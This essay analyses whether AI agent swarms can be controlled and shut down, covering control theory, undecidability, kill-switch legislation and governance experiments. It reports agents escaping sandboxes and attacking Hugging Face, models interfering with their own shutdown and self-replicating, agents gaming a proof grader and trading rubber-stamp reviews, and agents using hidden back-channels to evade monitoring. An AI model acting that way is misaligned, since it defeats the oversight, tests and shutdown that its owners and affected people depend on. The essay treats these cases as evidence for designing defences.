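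*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a single audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after it. It describes this reasoning as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The example of 1,200 agents needs the same caution, because its four states are invented and nobody has written out Ashby's table for a real swarm, with everything the agents might do and what each response would lead to.

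### Two agents and one signal

A controller with plenty of responses may still be unable to reach the state it wants. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a test for this. It applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the controller's signals. If n numbers describe the system, the matrix A holds the weights on the present state, and B holds the weights on the signals. The test is to write these blocks side by side:

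B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B

If the resulting matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent, the system is controllable. In control theory, "controllable" means that some sequence of signals can take the system from any state to any other in finite time.

Two agents are enough to show how the test works. Let x₁ and x₂ measure how much risk each agent takes, and let both agents receive the same broadcast signal u. At each step:

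x₁ becomes x₁ + u, and x₂ becomes x₂ + u

If both start at 0, the controller can move them to 5 and 5 but never to 5 and 3, because the difference between them never changes. B is the column (1, 1) and AB is also (1, 1), so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1, and full control would require rank 2. With a thousand unconnected copies receiving the same broadcast, the rank would still be 1.

Now suppose that the signal goes only to the first agent, and the second adds the first agent's current value to its own:

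x₁ becomes x₁ + u, and x₂ becomes x₂ + x₁

A signal of 3 moves the two agents from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and a signal of 2 then moves them to (5, 3). The columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its rank is 2, and the controller can steer both agents by signaling only the first.

The agents can be steered to different values without a link between them if they respond differently to the same signal. Suppose both receive the broadcast again, but the second agent keeps only half of its old value at each step. Signals of 4 and then 1 bring them to 5 and 3. So a mixture of models could be easier to steer to different values than a set of copies.

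An owner can avoid the problem with copies more simply, for example by sending each agent its own message or putting names in the broadcast. The linked pair is more useful as evidence that, as in the sheep model, cutting links between agents can make them harder to steer.

A system that passes the test may still not be under control in the ordinary sense. In the linked pair, the second agent reaches 3 and then jumps to 8 at the next step, because it adds the first agent's 5. The controller can bring the pair back to 5 and 3 every second step but can't keep it there.

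The agents can also take too much risk on the way to their targets. Suppose the unlinked second agent keeps 99% of its old value instead of half, which makes the two agents nearly identical. They still pass the test, but the signals have to be 200 and then −195, so both agents briefly take 40 times as much risk as either was meant to.

### How many members need their own signal

To calculate the rank, the controller has to know every entry in A and B, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that these are often unknown for complex networks. In 2011, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to estimate the number of signals from a map of who influences whom. One selects as many links as possible, with the restriction that no two of them start at the same member or end at the same member. This selection is called a maximum matching. Any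 member that has no selected link pointing at it needs its own signal. If the selection covers every member, one signal is enough. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) gives the rule as a formula:

signals needed = number of members − number of selected links (but at least 1)

In a chain of 100 agents, where each influences the next, all 99 links qualify and one signal is enough. If a central agent influences 99 others, it passes the same influence to all of them, as the broadcast did, so only one of its links can qualify and the group needs 99 signals. *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) notes that, surprisingly, the members needing direct signals tend not to be the best connected. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links need the most signals.

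The result depends heavily on how one draws the map, so it may be less discouraging than it seems for orchestrated swarms, which often have this star shape. Agents keep a record of their work, so each agent's next state depends on its present one, and on the map each agent therefore has a link to itself. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) explains that one signal is then enough if it goes to every agent. Adding these links to the star reduces the number of signals needed from 99 to 1. A real orchestrator can also send each agent different instructions, whereas the central agent in the model can pass on only a single number.

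The method can also fail when agents are exact copies of each other. The map shows which links exist but not how strong they are, and the method works for nearly all combinations of strengths, but not for those of exact copies. For example, the two unconnected agents with a shared broadcast both have loops, so going by the map, one signal should be enough, but the rank test shows that it can't control them separately.

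### When the members plan against the controller

These methods treat the system as linear, so that twice the signal has twice the effect. AI agents are not linear in this sense, since repeating an instruction doesn't double its effect. One justification for the approximation, reported in *Why we live in hierarchies*, is that the controllability of a nonlinear system resembles that of a linear one in many respects. The approximation is reasonable for small changes around familiar behaviour, but it is a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of an agent that suddenly abandons its task for another.

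The controller also needs to know the connections between agents, and those connections have to stay roughly the same. OpenAI thought it was running separate agents in July, so its map of those connections would have been empty.

The most serious gap is that the members of these networks don't plan, and neither do the simulated animals that follow a few leaders. Suppose an agent sees the signal u and adds its own adjustment w, so that x₁ becomes x₁ + u + w. If the agent always sets w to −u, its value never changes, whatever the controller sends. The system still passes the rank test, because the matrices A and B haven't changed.

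Game theory covers opponents who plan, and Ashby observed that its payoff table is the same as his table of outcomes. But a controller can use game theory only if it knows what the agents can do and what they are trying to achieve, and OpenAI knew neither in July.

### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

The third family of results concerns prediction. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a program that could do this existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether it would itself stop and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong. Computer scientists call this the halting problem and describe it as undecidable.

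Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend the result to harm. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2021. The proof assumes that a perfect harm-checker exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops.
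4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete a hospital's records if it found one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists. Knowing for certain whether the program would ever delete the records would require solving this problem, which has been open since 1742.

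Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable". They also cite Rice's theorem, which shows that any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, so deciding whether a machine is superintelligent would also be impossible.

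Their definition of containment is very demanding, because the guard must block every program that would do harm and allow all others. The task is easier if the guard may also block harmless programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result doesn't rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for some inputs. A guard could run only the programs it has cleared as harmless and block the rest. Blocking everything would be safe but useless, so the practical question is how many useful programs the guard can clear.

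An undecidable problem can still have cases that people are able to solve with enough work. One example is the "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard prediction is. The task is to find which very simple program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can do this for every size. When they wrote, the best known five-state program ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled those cases and proved that 47,176,870 steps is the maximum for a five-state program that stops. Six-state programs are far harder.

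Limiting the number of steps a program can run also helps a little. Anyone can find out whether a program does something within a million steps on a known input by running it in isolation for that many steps. This is harder with AI agents because much of their input doesn't exist yet, including messages from other agents and web pages that may change before the agents read them.

### Verifying a small part of the system

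Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. It works by restricting the kinds of program and input, and engineers have used it in safety-critical systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues consider it useless for a superintelligence, because solving problems such as epidemics and poverty would require unrestricted programs and the whole world as input.

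Even if the agents themselves can't be verified, an owner could verify a small program that checks their requests before they take effect. For example, every payment could go through a program that adds up the day's spending and refuses any request that would take the total above $1,000. An engineer can prove that the day's total never exceeds $1,000, however many agents there are and whatever they request, without having to predict any agent's behaviour.

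The proof doesn't show that the payments are sensible, and it holds only if the agents have no other way to pay. It was also possible only because "more than $1,000" has an exact meaning. Nobody has an exact definition of harm that software could apply to everything an agent might do.

The undecidability argument applies to a single program as much as to a swarm, but the number of agents can also make verification harder. In an open population, where any number of agents may join while the system is running, the general verification problem is undecidable even when each agent is simple. Researchers have found methods for particular cases.

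### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), concluding that powerful AI systems cannot be contained. He relies partly on earlier work on "boxing", which means restricting an AI to an isolated environment. That work includes a statement that most researchers seem to think such confinement is impossible to maintain. He also notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds "only for arbitrary programs".

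A proof about arbitrary programs leaves open whether people could contain a particular system that they had designed to be containable. The consensus that boxing is unlikely to work is evidence against containment, as are the July escapes, but neither proves that containment is impossible.

A different reply follows from Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires reliability, not certainty. People can't control trucks or power stations with certainty either, so we learn little about AI in particular by showing that it can't be controlled with certainty.

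A defender of Yampolskiy could answer that reliability isn't enough when one failure might be catastrophic. That is a good reason to require more evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is impossible to get.

Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are still confident, for practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle the matter.

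### What a proof would need

None of these results proves that swarms are controllable or uncontrollable. To prove that a particular swarm is controllable, someone would have to list the relevant states and acceptable outcomes, then show that the controllers have a suitable response to each state, can recognise the state in time and will use the response. They would also need a model of how the agents, including any that try to defeat the controls, affect one another and react to signals. Any part of the proof that relied on checking programs would have to be limited to a restricted class, such as payment requests.

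A proof that a swarm cannot be controlled would have to rule out every feasible safeguard. Ashby's law doesn't, because an owner may be able to reduce the variety of behavior that the controller must handle. Failing the rank test shows only that one set of signals is inadequate for one model of the system, and the owner can add more signals. Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an owner can manage with a cautious checker that covers a few programs.

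For now, the most realistic proofs are about limits, such as the most that a swarm can spend in a day. Their weak point is the assumption that the agents have no way around the limit. OpenAI's sandboxes depended on a similar assumption, which proved wrong in July. Mathematics can show what follows if the assumption is true, but engineers have to test the actual machines, credentials and networks to find out whether it is.

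## Whether a swarm can be shut down

An owner who can't predict what a swarm will do might still be able to switch it off, and a reliable off switch would make up for many other weaknesses. To shut down a swarm, someone has to notice that something is wrong, identify every running agent, have authority over the machines, stop the agents all at the same time, and undo what they left behind. OpenAI's staff did most of this in July 2026, but only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

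### Noticing and counting

The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, so a similar attack could begin and end before staff who review alarms once a day noticed it.

The damage can also look like an ordinary fault. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence had caused the outages, although he was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives more mundane causes: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. Officials and the companies have reported no evidence of malicious AI. Engineers could just as easily make the opposite mistake and spend the first hours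 of a real attack looking for a faulty router.

Once staff know that something is wrong, they need a list of the agents. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a permanent identifier that distinguishes it even from identical copies. The owner should link this identifier to a named person responsible for the agent and log the agent's actions under it. Agents shouldn't share a login, as OpenAI's agents did, because sharing makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

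The list of agents to shut down has to be nearly perfect. If it includes 99.9% of 10,000 agents, ten keep running. If one of those ten can start others, and it and each agent descended from it start one more every hour, that one agent will have become 1,024 after ten hours. In July, OpenAI's count missed one version of its research models for six days.

### Agents that outlive their orchestrator

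Suppose an orchestrator starts fifty agents to search contracts, and staff then shut it down because it has misunderstood the job. Each agent is a separate program with its own instructions, budget and credentials, so it keeps working unless something else stops it, and sends its results to an orchestrator that no longer exists. Some may have started agents of their own. Reid and colleagues call agents left running in this way "orphaned instances" and regard them as a sign that the owner isn't keeping track of its agents.

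The most direct remedy in their report is for an orchestrator that receives a stop signal to send it to its sub-agents, which send it to theirs. This works only if every agent in the chain passes the signal on. Suppose an orchestrator has ten sub-agents, each of those has ten, and each of those has ten more, for 1,111 agents in all. If one of the first ten has crashed, the 110 agents below it don't receive the signal and keep running. It would be safer for software outside the agents to record which agent started which, so that the owner can stop the descendants directly.

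Operators can also set agents to expire unless renewed. With a one-hour limit, an agent orphaned when its orchestrator stops can run for at most another hour, and will run for about half an hour on average if the orchestrator stops at a random moment. Expiry is especially useful when the list of agents is incomplete, because it also stops agents that nobody has found. It fails if agents can renew themselves or if a program grants every renewal automatically. It is also inconvenient for legitimate work, since an agent on a three-day task would need 71 renewals.

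Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of sub-agents, their requests and their resource use. Caps limit the damage orphaned sub-agents can do, but don't shut them down. With a cap of 50 sub-agents and ten requests a minute each, orphaned sub-agents could make no more than 30,000 requests in an hour.

A stop order must also take effect in the middle of a task. If the software checks an agent's permissions only at the start, revoking them later won't stop the agent during that task. Reid and colleagues therefore want the software to check permissions again before every privileged action.

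These controls suit an orchestrated swarm that one organisation runs. A self-organised swarm may have no central point from which to send a shutdown signal, but expiry and caps still work if the machines enforce them and the agents stay on those machines.

### Who can give the order

An owner has the right to stop a swarm as long as it runs on the owner's machines, but the person on duty may not have that right. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause the work, revoke access to tools and reverse actions. Without that authority, reviewers can approve what agents do but can't meaningfully intervene.

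In an open population, each owner can stop only its own agents, unless the owners have agreed on something else beforehand.

The US Congress is considering whether the government should be able to order a shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so, for example if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, which might begin with a milder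 step than a full shutdown, such as limiting access or reducing the system's computing power.

The bill might not have covered the July attack, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside "structured testing". It was still in committee in late November 2026.

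In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the power or create new problems. He has a point about speed, because 13 hours is not long for a secretary who must first consult other officials. But the duty to build a switch and keep it working doesn't depend on how fast the government acts, and it seems the more useful half of the bill.

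The government already has some power over access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order changes who can use a model, but it wouldn't stop agents that the developer is running itself, as OpenAI was in July. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar gap in Europe. They argue that regulators who check AI systems only periodically lack the tools to intervene in what agents do.

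### Stopping together and cleaning up

If staff need ten seconds to stop each agent, stopping 1,200 one at a time takes 200 minutes. Agents still running could notice that others have gone silent, and hand over their credentials or move their files. Cutting the agents' shared network connection or power stops them all at once. But a sudden stop can erase evidence and leave work half done, such as a payment sent but not recorded. An owner should decide beforehand which machines to freeze with their memory intact and which to turn off.

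Even a successful shutdown leaves the agents' changes in place. Reid and colleagues describe a harmless case from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from different companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file named as if it contained the list. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them there was no such list. Replacing all four agents might not have helped, because their successors would have found the same file.

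Other leftovers take a lot of work to clean up. If each took ten minutes, replacing the 956 secrets that agents read on OpenAI's systems would take about 159 hours. Some effects can't be undone. IBTimes UK reports that agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset wouldn't recover any copies that people had already downloaded.

### Viruses, botnets and Bitcoin

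Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, thinks the idea of switching off a superintelligence is silly. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, by shanzson, quotes him comparing it to trying to turn off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network. He adds that a superintelligent system could copy itself and turn people off first.

Nobody can switch off Bitcoin or a computer virus that has spread, but for different reasons. A virus is small enough to run on almost any computer, and the owner often doesn't notice it. Bitcoin runs openly on computers all over the world because their owners want it to, and many of them earn money from it. To be as hard to shut down, a swarm would need to run on computers whose owners either don't notice it or want it there.

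A large model is much harder to hide than a virus. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending one copy over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than four and a half days. The copy would also need a server with several specialised chips to run on, which a hijacked security camera doesn't have. Between two data centres with a 10-gigabit link, however, the transfer would take about 13 minutes.

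Someone also has to pay for the computing power a swarm uses. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, 100,000 agents cost $2.4 million a day. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute makes this argument in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). An attacker who uses a commercial model depends on a company that can watch the traffic and cut it off, and one who uses an open model, which anyone can download, still has to pay for computing power. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" (a network of hijacked devices that obey a remote controller).

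Cutting off a swarm's access to one company's model or to paid computing power may not stop it. Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, and attackers can steal computing power instead of paying for it. The model also doesn't have to run on every hijacked device. A few hundred agents on a few servers could direct millions of cameras and routers that run only a small piece of malicious code. To shut down such a swarm, people would have to find the servers and clean the devices.

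Law enforcement has had some success against ordinary botnets. On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced joint action with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The people behind those botnets had not planned for a controller that could rewrite its own code as investigators closed in, which a capable swarm might do.

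Anthony Aguirre worries about swarms that move off their developers' hardware. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he imagines an agent that arranges to run on a cloud provider's hardware, so that its developer no longer controls it. "They can't unplug you," he says. The cloud provider could still shut the agent down, but it would first have to learn that a customer was an AI agent, or that an agent was running on a customer's account without the customer's knowledge.

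The runaway swarms that AI companies disclosed in 2026 ran their models on the developers' own machines, and the developers eventually stopped them. This is good evidence that owners can shut down a swarm whose models stay on their machines. It is weaker evidence that no swarm has moved its models elsewhere, because the companies could not have disclosed a swarm that nobody had detected.

### Whether models can copy themselves

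To leave its owner's machines for good, a model has to obtain its own weights (the numbers set by training), get access to another computer, install itself there and keep running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, the institute's set of tests for these skills. The tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

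In the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models can replicate themselves, the models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute considered them unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without being caught. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Because the tasks are simplified, and many use simulated banks and cloud providers, the institute treats failure as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passes every test can.

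As a rough calculation, if an attempt requires four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it succeeds about 13% of the time. Twenty independent attempts have about a 94% chance of at least one success. A swarm could easily make twenty attempts, although each failure would give defenders another chance to notice.

The institute tested skills separately, but in a newer experiment, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), several models completed the whole sequence against vulnerable machines. They broke into a server and copied themselves there with all the software they needed to run. The copies then did the same to new targets. Staying hidden for months on a well-defended network is harder, and so is paying for the hardware.

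In several laboratory experiments, language models have interfered with their own shutdown or acted to keep another model running. Most of these experiments used invented situations in which being stopped conflicted with a task, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are poor evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use. Some of the July agents risked their own runs to help others, which doesn't fit a simple picture of self-preservation. For an owner, the experiments are mainly a reason to build a shutdown that works without the agents' cooperation, unlike one that relies on agents passing a stop signal to each other.

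### Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay posted on September 12, 2026, that in 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". The damage, he wrote, might reach hundreds of billions of dollars (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

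The word "persistent" in Amodei's forecast matters for whether such a swarm can be shut down. Suppose the swarm had hijacked three million devices, and their owners cleaned 10% of them each day. It would have to hijack 300,000 more every day to keep its size. The forecast implies that it could do this for a long time, on a far larger scale.

In the passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei assumes that the swarm would be more capable than the one in July but about as badly aligned, and that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate. The assumption about alignment is the most doubtful, because a company that deploys its strongest model with safeguards on would not repeat the July conditions. But Amodei also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

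Several security experts told Sabin that the forecast was implausible or too vague. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra points out that the internet consists of many networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers, and was built to survive the loss of any part. This is a strong argument against a complete takeover, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, because the lack of a central switch also makes it hard to remove something from the internet.

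A swarm that knocks out several large providers for days is a much more plausible danger than one that controls the entire internet, and it could still do enormous damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

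Amodei's prediction covers the period from March 12 to September 12, 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. It may still be unclear after that, because he predicted what a swarm could be capable of, and that could be true even if a year passed without such a botnet.

### What stopping costs

Stopping the July agents caused little disruption because no customer depended on their work. Stopping a swarm that schedules operations, answers emergency calls or runs a payment system would cause more.

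Even a chatbot outage can upset people. During one outage of Character.AI, an AI companion service, in June 2025, the AI Security Institute counted more than 30 times the usual number of posts per hour in a Reddit community devoted to the service. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

Dependence on a swarm also makes its owners slower to stop it. Suppose a real breach would cost $200 million and stopping the swarm would cost $5 million. Stopping is worth it if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 2.5%. If so many services rely on the swarm that stopping it costs $50 million, the chance has to exceed 25%. If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, a manager who makes this calculation would never stop the whole swarm on a single alarm in either case, and the agents would keep working while the manager looked for more evidence.

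Owners can make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping a backup. The AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may share the fault that caused the problem, so a backup from another developer, or one that uses no AI, would be safer but probably slower and more expensive to maintain. Owners also need to test the backup. If a hospital's schedulers have left since a swarm took over their work, it is better to find that out by switching the swarm off for an hour on a quiet Sunday than during an attack.

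## Controls on the group: limits, channels, rules and peer monitoring

Switching off a swarm is a last resort, and it is disruptive when people depend on the swarm's work. Owners would usually rather keep the agents working within bounds without watching each one. Fisheries and stock exchanges do something similar with people. They limit what any member can do, set rules for how members deal with one another, and count on members to report violations. In the second half of 2026, researchers and commentators proposed all three controls for swarms, and two experiments gave some early evidence about which work.

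### A hundred agents and a cheat

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on September 3, 2026. The researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures to prove. According to The Indian Express, the agents were allowed to use a message board, a shared knowledge library and direct messages. The researchers barred them from fooling the program that graded their proofs.

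Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat. One exploit turned an unsolved conjecture into a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "it will rain or it won't". A valid proof of the tautology does not settle the conjecture. The cheat spread immediately across the swarm through the library and direct messages. As in July, the trouble began with the harder problems.

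As the cheat spread and fewer unsolved conjectures remained, a few agents became reluctant to use it and then opposed those that did. They audited fraudulent proofs, warned others in public and private messages, staged boycotts, lodged formal complaints and proposed patches to the checking process. Nobody at DeepMind had prompted the cheating or the opposition.

The objectors exposed the fraud and organised resistance to it, but it is much less clear that they stopped it. The Indian Express doesn't report a fall in the number of false proofs or say that anyone adopted the patches. The objectors also started only after the cheat had spread.

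It would have been hard to catch up through audits alone. If a false proof takes one minute to produce and ten minutes to audit, one full-time cheat keeps ten auditors busy, so nine cheats would occupy 90 of the other agents. Patching the grader to reject the trick blocks every later use of it, but somebody with authority over the grader has to install the patch.

In July, an agent's doubts rarely changed even its own behaviour. DeepMind's agents had approved channels and a way to complain, which may explain the difference, but they also had different tasks. This is also a single case study, and a second run might have produced no objectors, or objectors that won.

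### What fishers and herders worked out

DeepMind's researchers looked for remedies in the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. Many economists had expected people who share a pasture or a fishery to ruin it, because each gains by taking more while everyone bears the cost. Ostrom studied communities that had avoided this, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to have:

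- It is clear who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people who must follow the rules have a say in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- There are quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users organise themselves.
- In larger systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones.

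One of her examples is the fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast. Every September the fishers drew lots for listed fishing spots, and then each boat moved along one spot a day. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would soon meet the fisher whose turn it was. That fisher had the best reason to object, so the village didn't need an inspector.

The DeepMind paper recommends two items from this list, growing penalties and a say in the rules. In a swarm, an agent's first false proof might lead to extra checks, its second to losing the right to add to the shared library, and its third to the end of its run. The agents in DeepMind's experiment shared the list of open conjectures and the library. Each false proof removed a problem from the list and made the library less reliable for everyone. That may be why some agents objected as the list shrank, though the timing alone doesn't establish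 it.

Even a small fine or a bad reputation matters to villagers in Ostrom's communities, because they expect to be neighbours next year. But an agent in a swarm whose budget runs out tomorrow has little to lose, as the July volunteers showed. To deter it, a penalty would have to affect something that training has made the agent pursue, such as passing its task.

The larger problem is that the rules serve the group's own aims. A self-governing fishery succeeds if it preserves the fish, because that is what the fishers wanted. The July agents also governed themselves fairly well, with several of the features on Ostrom's list, including vetoes, named owners and signed messages, but they used them to organise an attack. Her principles can help a group pursue a shared aim for longer, but the agents' owner still has to make sure that the aim is the right one.

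Monitoring is harder to arrange than penalties. As Davenport (2026) notes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the DeepMind paper calls ease of monitoring "the single most critical factor" in whether common governance can work, but it acknowledges that getting agents to monitor one another is an unsolved problem.

### Open channels that people can read

The paper's most practical advice is for operators to give agents communication channels that are attractive to use, structured and easy to audit. It argues that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels".

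The July attack gives this some support. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents found another route after OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using. The agents' first notes were harmless requests for missing files, which an approved message board could have handled.

An approved board also makes secret messages more suspicious, because agents no longer need them for ordinary requests, such as asking for a file. An agent that still avoids the board is more likely to have something to hide, so software can raise an alarm at the first hidden message without understanding what it means.

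But the cheat also spread across DeepMind's swarm through open channels. Agents that want to hide something have a reason to communicate elsewhere even when they have a good board, and they may learn to write differently where they expect people to read. Somebody also has to act on what the messages reveal, which OpenAI's staff didn't do in June.

To settle this, researchers could give the same tasks to several groups of agents, some with no channel, some with an open one and some with an open one that the agents know people monitor. They could then count the cheats, warnings and back-channels in each group. A single case study can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of monitoring it.

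### Nine days at Hugging Face

From November 5 to 13, 2026, Hugging Face ran an experiment in which a group of agents worked on software. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and produced more than 8,500 merged changes. According to the company's report, limits enforced from outside the group held, but the agents' reviews of each other's work deteriorated until they were trading approvals.

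The agents merged more than 900 changes a day, with about 20 messages for each. At ten minutes per change, people would need about 157 hours to review one day's output. That would take 20 full-time reviewers, so a company has a clear reason to have agents review the changes instead.

Approvals can decay like this without the agents planning it. Suppose two agents need each other's approval to merge their work. A careful review takes time and may start an argument, while a quick approval avoids both and makes the other agent more likely to approve quickly in return. Both agents finish sooner if neither reads the other's code. People do this too. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about twice as many changes without comment after output doubled.

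DeepMind's objectors seem to contradict this result, but the incentives may have differed. A false proof used up a conjecture that an honest agent could have worked on, whereas a careless approval usually harms whoever uses the software later, not the reviewer. This suggests that peer monitoring works best where cheating hurts those best placed to notice it, as it did in Alanya, but two experiments are too few to confirm that.

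An owner could make trading approvals less useful by assigning reviewers at random. In a group of 50, an agent would then have only a 1 in 49 chance of being reviewed by the agent it had just approved. All the agents could still be lenient, so the owner could also plant flaws in 2% of the changes and withdraw reviewing rights from any agent that approves one. An agent that approved everything would have about a 36% chance of keeping its rights through 50 reviews and a 13% chance through 100. Peer review would then depend on software outside the group to impose the penalty.

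A limit that held for nine days is much better evidence that limits work if the agents had a strong reason to get past it. OpenAI's repairs of July 6 lasted only about two days against agents that had such a reason. A spending cap can also work perfectly while thousands of badly reviewed changes go into a product.

### Reminders and whistleblowing

The essayist Rohit Krishnan proposes civic reminders and whistleblowing. In *How to control an agent swarm* (2026), he gives three reasons for the July attack: the models ran without their usual guardrails, they are gullible enough to lead one another astray, and they look for unsanctioned ways to earn rewards. He adds that the guardrails would mostly have prevented the hacking but wouldn't have shown whether the agents still "wanted" to do it.

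If agents are gullible, they may also respond to good advice. A civic reminder could simply be a message, shown to an agent just before a risky action, that someone else owns the system it is about to enter. In OpenAI's tests, such break-ins were over a hundred times rarer with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, which is encouraging. But the tests changed several things at once, so they don't show how much the wording contributed.

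The July record is less encouraging, because the agents already had clear instructions, discussed them at length and went around them. A reminder from the owner also competes with messages from peers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then appears to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would end in its own failure. On a board with 70,000 messages in five days, an hourly reminder would be one message among nearly 600. The reminder would probably work better in the standing instructions, or when the agent asks for permission to act.

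Whistleblowing requires less of the group, because one agent can be enough. The software developer Martin Fowler (2026) wrote in *Fragments* that there was "no sign of an AI whistleblower" in July. But some agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*. Such an agent needs only a channel for reporting what it has seen and a reason to use it.

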